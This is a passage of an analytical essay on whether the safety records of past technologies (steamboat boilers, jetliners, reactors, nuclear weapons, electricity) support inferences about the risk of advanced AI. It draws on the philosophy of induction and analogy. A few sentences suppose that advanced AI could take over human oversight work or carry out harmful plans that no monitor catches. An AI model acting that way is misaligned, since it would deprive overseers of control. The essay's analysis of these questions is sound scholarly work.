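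4. Would a failure have entered the record?

The question about kind comes from Norton's elements and Boyd's kinds. The question about surroundings comes from the example of the men in the room, because being in the room did not make them third sons. The question about variation addresses grue-like claims, since only cases that differ in the disputed respect can distinguish them from competing claims. Harman's requirement to reject rival explanations applies to the possibility that the record is clean because nobody wrote the failures down.

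A sample can mislead even when it is the same kind of thing as the case being predicted. A cook who has always lived by the sea has seen water boil at about 100°C thousands of times, and all water is the same substance. But on the summit of Everest it boils at about 70°C, because the boiling point also depends on air pressure. The cook would have learned more from ten readings at ten altitudes than from ten thousand in a harbour kitchen. The cook's count is still a good guide for every other kitchen in the harbour. A bad answer to one of the questions limits how far a person can project the property, but it does not show that the prediction is false.

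### What the test shows about "technology"

Technology is a mixed kind, closer to wax than to bismuth. Vaccines, ploughs, spreadsheets and nerve gas have little in common except that people made them for some purpose. But people who make and buy things usually want to survive using them, so they repair or abandon designs that hurt them. This could explain much of the safety record. The explanation is weaker where the makers want to do harm, as with weapons, and where the harm arrives late or falls on other people, as with coal. It would cover advanced AI only if people noticed a dangerous design while they could still abandon it.

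A technology's safety also depends largely on its surroundings. Deaths per mile driven in the United States have fallen by more than 90% since the 1920s, and better roads, seat-belt laws and campaigns against drunk driving helped, along with better cars. Civilisation has survived nuclear warheads because of how governments and officers have behaved, and little about the warheads themselves guarantees its survival. An optimist can fairly reply that the governments, courts and markets that kept past technologies safe still exist. But much of those institutions' work consists of people noticing problems and deciding what to do about them, and advanced AI could take over some of that work. The technology itself might then change its surroundings.

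The main strength of the record of past technologies is its variety, which critics often overlook. These technologies ran on muscle, steam and uranium, and they spread over a few years or over centuries, under both kings and parliaments. If fast adoption or ignorant governments were enough to cause a catastrophe, one should have happened by now. The record is therefore evidence against the claim that AI will be catastrophic *simply* because it is spreading fast or because politicians don't understand it. It is much weaker evidence about general cognitive ability, which hardly varied among past technologies. Chess programs beat people at only one task, and the AI systems now in use add some variation but are still below the level in dispute. The record so far fits "technologies are safe" and "technologies are safe if they are less capable than people" equally well.

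The record of failures would include any modern catastrophe short of extinction, but smaller failures and near misses are often missing, most often for the most dangerous technologies. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and for over a decade officials blamed contaminated meat. To judge whether skill or luck has prevented catastrophes, we would need to know how close people came to them.

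The critics' count of more capable groups that ruined the people already there has a similar gap. Nobody designed those groups, whereas people do design AI, so critics can't infer a probability for AI from those three disasters, just as optimists can't infer one from a thousand inventions.

### Licensing facts need support too

An obvious objection to Norton is that chemists know only by induction that elements are uniform. The fact that justifies the inference about bismuth then needs its own justification, and Hume's problem arises again. Norton answered in 2003 that scientists routinely trace support back from one fact to another, and that nobody had shown the chain to be infinite or harmful, though he left open how it ends.

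Two philosophers, John Worrall and Tom Kelly, then asked Norton how inductive inference can begin, since a person who knows only particular facts has no general fact to license a first generalisation. Norton replies in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* that people can adopt the general fact as a provisional hypothesis, provided that they later find support for it. If they find none, they have to give up the inference. As a science matures, its facts come to support one another in many directions, so it doesn't need a series of ever more general claims. Some of this support is circular, but Norton argues that the circularity is harmless unless it produces a contradiction or leaves the facts undetermined.

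Whether this answers Hume is a question for philosophers, and it affects optimists and critics alike. The provisional step, assuming first and checking later, is riskier for AI than for chemistry. Chemists lose little by assuming for a year that samples of bismuth are alike and then checking. Someone who assumes that people will keep control of advanced AI, and plans to check later, may discover the mistake through the catastrophe that the assumption ruled out. For AI, the evidence has to come beforehand, from weaker systems and limited trials where a failure would do little harm.

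Norton holds that a fact can license an inference even if the person making it doesn't know the fact. Ruth Weintraub objects that someone who doesn't know that bismuth is an element isn't entitled to generalize from a few samples of it. Norton replies that the fault then lies in the person's beliefs, not in the logic. He may be right about logic, but people deciding about AI are in the position Weintraub describes. If some unknown fact makes all technologies safe, the optimist's count is a good induction, but nobody is yet entitled to rely on it.

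### Counts without a known mechanism

Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane explained, in 1971, how it relieves pain. They had good reason to trust it, because they could count the cases in which it had worked. *Enumerative Induction* argues that such simple counting is common in everyday life and in science, and that people mistrust it more than they should. Critics ask too much when they give a record no weight until someone has found the mechanism.

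Aspirin does well on the four questions, which don't require a known mechanism. Every tablet contains the same compound, which makes the tablets one kind whether or not anyone knows how the compound works. The patients varied widely, and bad reactions often came to a doctor's attention. Still, doctors didn't connect aspirin with Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children, until around 1980. Decades of use had shown that aspirin was safe for most people, but not that it was safe for feverish children.

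Counting is strongest when the sample is random. In *MS 473-474 (1903)*, the manuscript of a lecture, the American logician Charles Peirce describes drawing from a finite collection so that, in the long run, every member would come up as often as any other. He thought that this kind of induction was far more certain than any other and could come close to proof. Someone who samples this way doesn't need a theory of why the members have the property being counted, because the method of drawing justifies the inference from the sample to the whole collection.

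The long record of harmless inventions would be excellent evidence that an invention picked at random from next century's patents will be safe. It is weaker evidence about advanced AI, which people are asking about because they expect it to do what no earlier technology could. The past technologies were also not a random sample from a collection that included advanced AI.

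## Finding out what kept a past technology safe

John Vane explained aspirin's pain relief by finding the step that the drug interrupts. Injured tissue makes prostaglandins, which make nerves more sensitive to pain, and aspirin stops the body from making them. Explaining why a technology has been safe likewise requires identifying a mechanism.

*Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) gives a widely cited definition of a mechanism as a set of entities and activities whose organisation produces regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. When one nerve cell signals to another, the entities are the cells and the molecules that pass between them, and the activities are releasing, crossing the gap and binding. In a mechanism A→B→C, each arrow stands for an activity that someone can name, and an arrow nobody can explain is a gap in the explanation. The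 mechanism must also work the same way, always or mostly, under the same conditions, so it supports claims about what would have happened if one part had been different.

Their examples come from neurobiology and molecular biology, and they leave open whether the definition fits social mechanisms, which matter here because safety usually depends on people as well as machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* adds that philosophers who study mechanisms have mostly avoided giving strict conditions for what counts as one. The demand for an explanation without gaps is still useful. "People controlled the technology, so it caused no catastrophe" leaves out the steps between the control and the outcome, and whoever believes it should be able to supply them.

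Safety is also awkward to explain because it is the absence of harm. A full account has to describe both how the technology could cause harm and what stops that process at a particular step. In a steam boiler, fire heats the water, the pressure rises, and the iron can tear. A safety valve stops this process because the rising pressure lifts the valve and lets steam escape before the iron tears.

### Three ways to test a candidate cause

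The most direct test is to compare periods or places that had the suspected cause with others that didn't. According to Fressoz's *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, the French government set safety standards for steam boilers in the nineteenth century, while the British government left the matter to industrialists. But a difference in the number of explosions between the two countries would be weak evidence about the effect of the standards unless one also knew how many boilers each country had, how hard they ran and who maintained them.

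A second test is to trace the steps from the proposed cause to the result, which can show that the cause is irrelevant even when its timing fits. If a safety device arrived in the year that accidents fell but nobody switched it on, it didn't cause the fall. But a plausible chain of steps is easy to invent, and a person who already knows the result will tend to find steps that lead to it.

The remaining test is to rule out other causes, including luck. Luck is unlikely to explain why a thousand boats ran for years without an explosion, but it could well explain why a handful of dangerous moments passed without disaster.

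### Steamboat boilers before and after two Acts of Congress

Steamboats on the Mississippi, Ohio and other western rivers of the United States exploded often enough to bring about the first federal safety regulation. Thomas Haldeman, a steamboat captain, counted 2,563 people killed in 233 explosions nationwide between 1818 and 1848. A 1993 recount put the deaths at 2,221 over roughly the same period (Bernhardt, 2008, *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*).

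The U.S. Congress passed steamboat safety laws in 1838 and 1852. The first followed the explosion of the *Moselle* near Cincinnati in April 1838, which killed 151 people. It required inspections every six months, but gave inspectors no criteria and had boat owners pay them $5 a visit. The Act of 1852 was much stricter. Inspectors had to test each boiler every year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. They also licensed engineers and pilots, and boats had to carry a safety valve in a locked case, where the crew couldn't tamper with it. The Act also barred officials from issuing papers to passenger steamboats that did not comply.

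Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, estimated explosions and deaths on the western rivers for each year from 1825 to 1860, and divided them by the distance people travelled. Averaging their yearly rates over three periods gives these figures:

| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1838, before either Act took hold | 34 | 286 |
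| 1839–1852, under the 1838 Act | 9 | 88 |
| 1853–1860, under the 1852 Act | 2 | 28 |

Langlois and colleagues conclude that only the 1852 Act made a difference, although the death rate fell by about 69% after each Act. Boilers had been getting safer since the 1820s, so the rate would have been lower after 1838 even without the Act passed that year. When they allowed for that trend, the age of the boats and how many people they carried, the 1838 Act had no detectable effect and the 1852 Act had a large one. Projecting the earlier trend forward gave 9.5 explosions per billion person-miles for 1853, against an actual 2.2. By 1860 the projection was 3.7 and the actual rate was still 2.2, so part of the 1852 Act's effect may have been to bring forward improvements that were coming anyway.

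Several other changes that could explain the improvement in boiler safety came at almost the same time as the 1852 Act. Just before it, boat owners widely adopted separate pumps that could feed the boiler while the boat stood at a dock. Glass water gauges became practical around 1850, wrought iron replaced cast iron in boiler heads, and in 1849 the government printed 10,000 copies of a report on why boilers explode. Langlois and colleagues checked the timing by testing for a break in the data in other years. They found none in 1848 or 1850, and the breaks in 1854 and 1856 were weaker than the one in 1852. This is evidence against the pumps being the whole explanation, but it can't rule them out, because boats adopted them gradually, there are only 36 yearly figures, and a single disaster can dominate a year's deaths. The Act also required an adequate water supply, so it may have worked partly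 by spreading the pumps.

Tracing how the explosions happened makes the case stronger. Most occurred at or near a dock. The older pumps ran off the main shaft, so they stopped when the boat stopped, while the fire kept burning. Tubes carrying hot gas ran through the boiler, and Bernhardt says that they typically had only an inch of water above them, compared with about 14 inches in a locomotive. Once the water fell below the tubes, the iron overheated and weakened until the steam pressure broke it. A pump that works at the dock prevents this sequence from starting. The water test addresses another cause of explosions by finding weak iron before anyone lights a fire under it. The 1838 inspections didn't include such a test, and an inspector couldn't tell just by looking at a boiler whether it would hold.

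Tracing the steps also rules out the Evans safety guard as an explanation for the fall in steamboat deaths. The guard used a metal alloy that melted at a set temperature to warn of an overheated boiler, and the Treasury Department had put it on hundreds of steamboats by 1855. Bernhardt reports that it apparently didn't work well, though anyone who only compared dates would give it credit. Engineers hated it, and their resistance had ended its use by the early 1860s.

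The choice of measure also matters. A writer in Scientific American recalled that disasters had been "constantly on the increase" before the 1852 Act. He was right about the number of disasters, since the estimates by Langlois and colleagues imply about 30 deaths in 1825 and about 240 in 1852. But travel had grown forty-fold, and the risk per mile had fallen by four-fifths. A mechanism also protects only against harms whose causes it interrupts. Of the 487 deaths on steamers that Scientific American reported for 1860, 308 were caused by collisions, which a sound boiler does not prevent.

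### Why jetliners are reliable

Jetliners are a harder case, because the official explanation of their safety can't be right. Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, starts from a rule of the US aviation regulator, the FAA, that each system whose failure could bring down an airliner must average at least a billion hours between failures. To show this by testing, engineers would have to run one system without a failure for more than 114,000 years. Testing many copies at once would shorten the wait, but not enough to make it practical.

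Engineers get around this on paper by duplicating parts. If each of two units has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing over some period, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million. But failures aren't always independent. Birds fly in flocks, so a bird strike on one engine makes a strike on the other more likely, and an engine that explodes can damage the rest of the aircraft. The tests behind the calculation are also open to doubt. Regulators fire freshly killed birds from a cannon into running engines, and experts still argue about what kind of bird to use, how many, and at what speed. Such doubts don't matter much for most machines, but they undermine a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

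Yet airliners do turn out to be about as reliable as the regulators predict, and thousands of near-identical aircraft have flown enough hours to show it. Downer's explanation is that the industry relies on something other than its tests, in three parts that depend on one another:

- **A stable design.** Manufacturers have refined the same basic airliner for about seventy years. Electronic flight controls and composite materials promised large savings in fuel, but makers waited until military aircraft had used them for decades.
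- **A very large service record.** Aircraft of similar design fly so many hours that rare faults have time to appear, and regulators can judge a new model largely by how its predecessors did.
- **Repairs after each accident.** Investigators find the cause of a failure, sometimes after years of searching the sea floor, and designers change the aircraft. The repair keeps its value only because the next model is nearly the same.

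The Comet, the first jet airliner, illustrates these parts. After two Comets were lost in the early 1950s, investigators found that stress had been cracking the fuselage at the corners of the squarish windows. The manufacturer's pressure tests had missed this because they didn't reproduce some conditions of real flight. Airliners have had rounded windows since.

People never quite finish learning what keeps a technology safe. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, describes a Boeing 737 that lost eighteen feet of its fuselage over Hawaii in 1988, twenty years after the model entered service. A flight attendant was killed. Boeing had divided the skin into small panels so that a tear would stop after one or two of them. But salt water had seeped between the layers of metal, corroded them and helped cracks form, and the skin tore far beyond that limit.

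Rival explanations of airline safety, such as better pilot training, radar and air traffic control, probably account for much of the overall fall in crashes. They explain less well why the aircraft themselves so rarely fail, which is Downer's concern. Downer also compares airliners with military aircraft, which come from much the same industry. Military designers take more risks with new ideas, and by his account their aircraft are orders of magnitude less reliable.

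His other comparison is Concorde, an airliner that broke with the standard design. It cruised at more than twice the speed of other airliners, which required a new wing, new alloys and a nose that moved so that the pilots could see the runway. Only 14 entered service. Concorde had no fatal crash from 1976 until July 2000, when one crashed on take-off from Paris. Before then, a person who only counted fatal crashes would have called it one of the safest airliners in the world. It made about 50,000 flights in all, so a single crash gave it a far worse rate than ordinary jetliners.

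One crash is weak evidence about a crash rate. If Concorde had been as safe as an aircraft that crashes once in a million flights, the chance of at least one crash in 50,000 flights would still have been about 5%. The record of its Soviet counterpart, the Tupolev Tu-144, also suggests a higher crash rate, with two crashes and only 55 passenger flights, although neither crash happened on a passenger flight. These cases are consistent with Downer's explanation but don't prove it. They do show that Concorde's long crash-free record before 2000 was weak evidence of its safety, because it had made so few flights.

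Because the mechanism depends on people's habits, it can also weaken while the safety record still looks good. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer discusses the 737 that lost a section of its fuselage in January 2024, apparently because someone had left out the bolts. Most failures of modern airliners come from something that tests couldn't have revealed, but a missing bolt is an ordinary mistake. Downer is wary of concluding much from one event, but he takes it, along with the earlier crashes of the 737 MAX, as a sign that Boeing had become less willing to make the expensive choices its reliability depended on. Such a change would show up in crash counts only years later.

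### From jetliners to reactors

Downer opens with a manager in Chinese infrastructure who told a forum of experts that engineers could make nuclear power safe the way they had made flying safe. The manager was reasoning from a source, the jetliner, to a target, the reactor, and the two have much in common. They are about equally complex and equally old, and both need extreme reliability. In the United States, each has its own regulator, which approves new designs by combining tests with calculations.

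If Downer is right, none of the features that reactors share with jetliners made jetliners reliable. In 2011 the world had about 400 working power reactors. Even if all of them had run without an accident since the start of the nuclear age, they would have logged only about a tenth of the hours needed to demonstrate the reliability that regulators require. Reactors also differ from one another far more than airliners do. They come in several basic types, each type has generations, and builders adapt each plant to its site, so a lesson from one reactor is less useful for the next. The manager's premise is therefore true, but his conclusion doesn't follow, because reactor builders can copy aviation's paperwork but not its seventy years of experience with similar aircraft.

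The industry's response to accidents supports this. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts argued that the reactors involved differed too much from other reactors for the accidents to be evidence about the rest. If so, the safe years of the other reactors are also poor evidence about a new one. Estimates that Downer cites put the historical rate of serious meltdowns between one in 1,300 and one in 3,600 reactor-years. With 400 reactors, that is one every three to nine years, much more often than official assessments predicted.

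This doesn't make nuclear power especially deadly. Coal has killed far more people per unit of electricity. At Three Mile Island in 1979, part of the core melted, but the containment building kept in nearly all of the radioactive material. Containment is also a safety mechanism, one that limits the damage from a failure instead of preventing it. Containment buildings are better evidence for the safety of reactors than aeroplanes are. If Downer is right, a country that builds many reactors to one design, as France largely did, should learn more from each fault than a country that uses many designs.

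### Nuclear weapons and the problem of luck

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The usual explanation is deterrence, in which each side holds back because the other would retaliate, together with the locks and procedures that guard against accidents. A serious rival explanation is that people were lucky.

In January 1961 an American bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One of the bombs went through most of the steps to detonation, and in 1969 an engineer at Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a disaster. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its captain wanted to prepare the torpedo for firing, and Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened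 to be aboard, talked him out of it. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported it as a false alarm, although he wasn't certain.

A mechanism in Machamer and colleagues' sense works the same way under the same conditions, and nobody can be confident that a different officer in Petrov's position would have done what he did. Arkhipov could easily have been on another submarine, and the switch was the last barrier left. One can still read these incidents as successes. Designers put the switch in the bomb to stop an accident, and it did. Petrov's superiors might have waited for radar confirmation even if he had passed on the alarm. The accounts of the submarine come from crew members speaking decades later, and they disagree.

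The length of the record can't settle this. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% in every year since the Soviet Union first tested a bomb in 1949, the chance of getting through the 77 years to 2026 without a nuclear war would be 0.99⁷⁷, or about 46%. At 0.1% a year, it would be about 93%. The record is therefore only about twice as likely under the lower risk, even though the higher risk is ten times as large. Someone who started out thinking the two equally likely would still give the higher one a probability of about a third.

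Near misses are better evidence than the quiet years, because they show how close events came to war and what stopped them. The record of near misses is also biased, since governments keep many of them secret and storytellers prefer the closest calls. In the known incidents, deterrence, careful procedures and luck probably all helped prevent war, but nobody knows how much each contributed.

### Control, slow adoption and repair

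The two cases and the near misses are relevant to the three mechanisms that proponents most often credit with keeping technology in general safe: human control, slow adoption, and failures that people can notice and repair before a worse one happens.

Some cases support human control as an explanation for safety. After the Paris crash, officials withdrew Concorde's certificate and grounded the fleet for over a year. But control by itself explains little. Steamboat engineers had full control of their boilers, yet Bernhardt describes how they habitually disabled the safety valve. They did this because a boat short of power in a strong current could hit the rocks, and such wrecks had drowned many more passengers than explosions had killed. The change after 1852 was that inspectors gained some of the control and had a test to apply. Few technologies are outside human control, which also makes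 it hard to compare them with those under it. The closest examples may be living things that people released and couldn't call back, such as the rabbits that overran Australia, which did lasting damage but caused no catastrophe. The evidence suggests that safety usually needs control, but it doesn't show how much control is enough or who must have it.

Slow adoption has the weakest support of the three as a separate cause. Steamboat travel grew forty-fold in 27 years while the death rate per mile fell, and the traffic may have helped by exposing faults sooner. Nuclear weapons went from first test to first use in three weeks. In aviation, designs changed slowly, but jet travel spread fast. Records of how long countries took to adopt past inventions can show that adoption was slow, but not that slowness kept people safe. Slowness probably helps mainly by giving people time to find and repair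 faults, in which case it is part of the third mechanism.

Correctable failure is the best supported explanation. For both boilers and jetliners, one can point to the failures, the repairs and the later fall in the failure rate. Reliability is worse where Downer finds the conditions for learning missing, as with Concorde and reactors. But this evidence only shows that repairs reduced ordinary harm. An exploding boiler could at worst destroy one boat and some of its neighbours. No boiler or airliner could have caused a catastrophe, so the repairs can't be what prevented one. Optimists have to assume that whatever reduces small failures also prevents very large ones. That is plausible where a large failure starts as a small one that nobody stops in time, but not where the first serious failure is already the catastrophe. The steamboat trade had 233 explosions to learn from, by Haldeman's count,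 but nobody could learn from nuclear war through repeated failures.

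## Comparing AI with a single past technology

Many people who argue about AI reason from a single past technology, as LeCun does with the turbojet and others do with electricity or the atom bomb. The number of cases can't make such an argument strong. By Laplace's rule, one past technology that caused no catastrophe leaves a one in three chance that the next one will, whether the past technology was electricity or the zip. If electricity is a better guide to AI than the zip, it must be because of what electricity and AI have in common.

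The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the usual form of the argument. A source resembles a target in some known respects and has a further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature too. Rules such as Laplace's turn counts of past cases into a probability, but nobody has found an acceptable rule for analogies. John Stuart Mill tried in the nineteenth century, proposing that if two things agree in nine of their ten known properties, the chance that they agree in any other property is 0.9.

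Mill's rule has the same weakness as the lists of inventions, because the answer depends on how one divides up the items being counted. "Useful in hospitals" and "useful in schools" could count as one similarity between AI and electricity or as two. The person drawing up the list also usually has a side to argue, so an optimist will find many similarities and a critic many differences.

Some similarities are also irrelevant. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "has the same length as", said of lines. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect lines of the same length to do so.

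A similarity can even count against the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which makes life on Mars a little more plausible. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago and so less like Antarctica, yet life was more likely then, because cold hinders life. Similarly, the fact that whole economies come to depend on both electricity and AI is a reason for concern, because dependence makes a technology harder to switch off.

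### What a good comparison needs

Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, set stricter conditions in the 1960s. She used three terms from the economist John Maynard Keynes. The *positive analogy* is the set of features we know the source and target share, the *negative analogy* is the set of known differences, and the *neutral analogy* is the set of source features that the target may or may not have.

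The positive analogy between electricity and AI includes their use in most of the economy and their sale over a network by a few large suppliers. The negative analogy includes AI agents' ability to plan, which electric current lacks. Electricity has not caused a catastrophe, which belongs to the neutral analogy because nobody knows whether the same will be true of advanced AI.

Hesse held that we may infer a neutral feature only under three conditions. The source and target must have observable similarities, the shared features must be causally connected to the inferred one in the source, and the target must not be known to lack anything essential to the source. Physicists once modelled the flow of heat on the flow of a fluid, but they discovered that the total amount of heat, unlike the total amount of fluid, does not stay constant. For Hesse, that discovery made the comparison unacceptable.

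The simplest argument from electricity fails her causal condition. Wide use didn't make electricity safe, so AI's wide use is no reason to expect AI to be safe.

The condition may be too strict, though. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its light, its crooked path and its noise. Metal points attracted the fluid, so he guessed that they would attract lightning too. His guess was right, although he knew of no causal connection between the twelve properties and attraction to metal points. But he could test it without risking much, and he ended with the words "Let the experiment be made." Nobody can test a guess about catastrophe that way.

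Paul Bartha, a philosopher at the University of British Columbia, replaced Hesse's conditions with two of his own in his 2010 book *By Parallel Reasoning*:

1. **Prior association.** The person making the argument must state a clear link, in the source, between the shared features and the inferred one. It can be a cause, a strong statistical pattern or a mathematical proof.
2. **Potential for generalization.** There must be reason to think that the same link could hold in the target, and no known difference that would break it.

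Under these requirements, a difference matters only if the link depends on it. For example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, which suggests that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. Boxes differ from rectangles in an obvious and important way, so Hesse's rule about essential properties could lead us to reject this good argument. On Bartha's account, we check whether any step of the proof for rectangles is bound to fail in three dimensions.

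Bartha also wrote the encyclopedia's entry on analogy, so its criticisms of Hesse come from the author of a rival account. A comparison that meets his own requirements makes a conclusion worth investigating but doesn't give it a probability, a limit that matters for AI. In the 1930s the pharmacologist Otto Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made mice curve their tails into an S, which only morphine was known to do. He conjectured that it might also kill pain, and researchers then tested it on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally people. The analogy justified running these tests, but doctors needed the results to justify prescribing the drug.

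Norton holds that every induction depends on local facts, so he would look for a fact that covers both things being compared. Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, replies that the comparison is often meant to help discover this fact. For example, "people keep control of what they build" would cover both electricity and advanced AI if it were true, but the disagreement is about whether it will be true of advanced AI.

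### The extrapolator's circle

The philosopher Daniel Steel studied the same difficulty in biology and social science. *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott's review of Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*, describes the simplest approach as assuming that a finding carries over to the target unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. Oddly, this rule makes the inference easier the less we know about the target, because we have fewer reasons for doubt. An optimist who says that AI will be as safe as electricity until someone proves a difference relies on this rule.

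It is better to check that the source and target work in the same way, but this leads to a problem Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. To know that the target is similar enough, we seem to need to know how it behaves, and if we knew that, we wouldn't need the source.

Steel's solution is to compare only the stages at which source and target are likely to differ. His main example is aflatoxin, a poison that mould produces on food. It caused liver cancer in rats but not in mice, and researchers could not ethically feed it to people to find out which animal was the better guide. So they compared how rats, mice and people process it.

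The early stage was similar in mice, rats and humans. At a later stage, mice were extremely good at making the poison harmless, while rats and humans were not. In rats, the poison also bound to DNA and caused a particular kind of mutation, and researchers found the same kind in human cells in the laboratory. They concluded that the rat was the better model, without tracing the whole process in a living person.

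Steel adds that a late stage is especially informative if every effect has to pass through it. If the poison's effect reaches that stage in humans, any earlier differences between humans and rats didn't stop it, and researchers don't need to know what those differences are.

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, argues that this method is less useful for predicting something that hasn't yet happened in the target. In the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten the toxin and some had developed liver cancer. The remaining question was whether the cancers were caused by aflatoxin or by hepatitis B, which was common in the same populations. Khosrowi contrasts this with a plan to hand out insecticide-treated bed nets in a region that has never had them. The nets prevent malaria only if people hang them over their beds, and in some places people have used them for fishing. Statistics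 from the new region can't show how people there will use the nets, because they have never had any.

Khosrowi suggests two partial solutions. Researchers can test part of the process, for instance by checking that the insecticide kills local mosquitoes. They can also ask local people how they would use the nets, although people may misjudge their own behaviour or give the answer they think will get them free nets.

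Advanced AI is a harder case than the bed nets because the target doesn't exist yet. Developers can test parts of the process on current systems, such as whether a monitor detects errors they planted. But a current system is more like the rat than like human cells in a dish, so someone still has to argue that the tested stage will work the same way in a more capable system.

A new technology can also change the conditions that made the old inference work. One of Steel's examples is an irrigation project in a Malaysian village that let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first most villagers gained. Then landowners needed machines to harvest in time for the second planting, so poorer villagers lost wages, and the customs that rich farmers had used to keep their workers' loyalty declined. Even a correct account of the village before the project would have been a poor basis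 for predicting what it would be like afterward.

### Electricity and nuclear technology

Bartha's requirements apply to each conclusion separately, so a comparison can support one conclusion but not another. The electricity rows below draw on the general history of electrification. Most of the nuclear rows draw on *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), which reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to recommend ways to govern AI.

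| Conclusion about AI | Link in the source | Difference that could break it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From electricity** | | | |
| Large economic gains come after firms reorganise | Factories gained most after they changed their layout | Advanced AI could do some of the reorganising | Plausible, less so for advanced AI |
| One fault can hit many users at once | Users share a grid | None obvious, since many firms share a few models | Plausible |
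| AI won't cause a catastrophe | Fuses and wiring rules keep faults small | Nothing like a fuse reacts to a bad plan | Fails |
| **From nuclear technology** | | | |
| Rivals reject controls that lock in one country's lead | The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan | Companies lead in AI, not governments | Plausible |
| Controlling a scarce input slows the spread | Bombs need uranium or plutonium | Chips are harder to detect, and people can copy trained models | Plausible in part |
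| An inspectorate can monitor AI as it monitors reactors | Inspectors can measure nuclear material | Software is intangible and changes quickly | Fails as a direct copy |
| AI will cause a catastrophe | None, since nuclear weapons haven't caused one | Makers design bombs to destroy | Fails |

The comparison with electricity is most clearly relevant to the economic conclusion. American factories began installing electric motors in the 1890s, but at first many owners replaced the steam engine and kept the old shafts and belts. Much of the productivity gain came in the 1920s, when factories put a small motor on each machine and could arrange the machines in the order of the work. Firms that give staff an AI system without changing how work moves between people are in a similar position to those early owners.

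Comparing AI with the electricity grid also supports a warning. In August 2003 a software fault silenced the alarms in an Ohio utility's control room, and operators didn't notice as their power lines failed. The failures spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power. If thousands of firms rely on the same AI model, a fault in it could affect them all on the same day. The blackout was far from a catastrophe, so the comparison only supports a conclusion about lesser harms.

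The argument from electricity to the safety of AI fails both of Bartha's requirements. Fuses and wiring rules do explain why a fault in one house seldom harms the next. But a household fault, like a boiler explosion, could never have caused a catastrophe, so fuses can't explain why electricity hasn't caused one. The way a fuse works is also specific to electricity. A fuse is a thin piece of metal that melts when too much current flows through it, and a bigger fault melts it faster, so the danger itself triggers the protection. An AI agent carrying out a harmful plan may use no more power than one doing its job, so developers would need some other safeguard, and the record of electricity is no evidence of how well it would work.

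Some lessons from nuclear history hold up better because they depend on how governments behave rather than on physics. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. According to one account in Hatz's review, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the two superpowers could destroy each other and both stood to gain from limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Governments dislike being locked into second place whether the technology depends on uranium or software.

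The philosopher Toby Ord draws another lesson from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Soviet spies obtained secrets from the project, so he concludes that developers shouldn't leave safety work until just before they build powerful AI, since rivals would be close behind and there would be little time for it. This lesson may be even stronger for AI than for the bomb, because if secrets leaked from a military laboratory in wartime, they will probably leak from companies too.

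Nuclear weapons have not caused a catastrophe, so comparing AI to them gives no precedent for an AI catastrophe. A critic might reply that the comparison is about the *capacity* for catastrophe. Nuclear weapons clearly have that capacity, since physicists can calculate the energy a warhead releases, and governments have built thousands of warheads and the missiles to deliver them. Nobody has a comparable calculation that leads from an AI system's abilities to mass death. There are arguments that advanced AI could have this capacity, but the comparison with nuclear weapons does not support them.

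Optimists have a similar problem when they infer from the decades without nuclear war that people will also manage AI, because nobody knows how much of that record was luck. Even the part that deterrence explains may not carry over to AI. Deterrence works on leaders who fear retaliation, so it may restrain a government that builds AI but not the AI system itself.

Hatz's main finding is that people use the nuclear comparison for several purposes that don't require AI and nuclear technology to be closely similar. They use it to borrow concepts for thinking about conflict, to warn of approaches that failed, and to make bold proposals easier to discuss. One proposal adapts the idea of mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. In the AI version, a state doesn't seek dominance through superintelligent AI because its rivals could sabotage its computing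 infrastructure.

Hatz is right that borrowing a concept requires little similarity. But predicting that the AI version would keep the peace requires much more similarity, including in the ability to see when a rival is close to dominance. The warnings also require some similarity, though it may be between governments rather than technologies. The review covers only works that recommended something for AI, which probably leaves out many authors who found no lessons in the comparison. Its 43 works show how widely researchers use nuclear history, but not how often the lessons are correct.

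### Whether to use analogies at all

Some people who write about AI risk think the debate should rely much less on analogies and much more on detailed arguments about how AI systems work. Their main complaint is that people choose the comparison that suits them. Someone worried about AI compares it with a pet chimpanzee that attacks someone when it grows up, but could just as easily have chosen a golden retriever. Comparisons also bring in assumptions that nobody has argued for. Calling AI an alien species, for example, suggests that it shares no history or concepts with humans, although developers train today's systems on an enormous amount of human writing.

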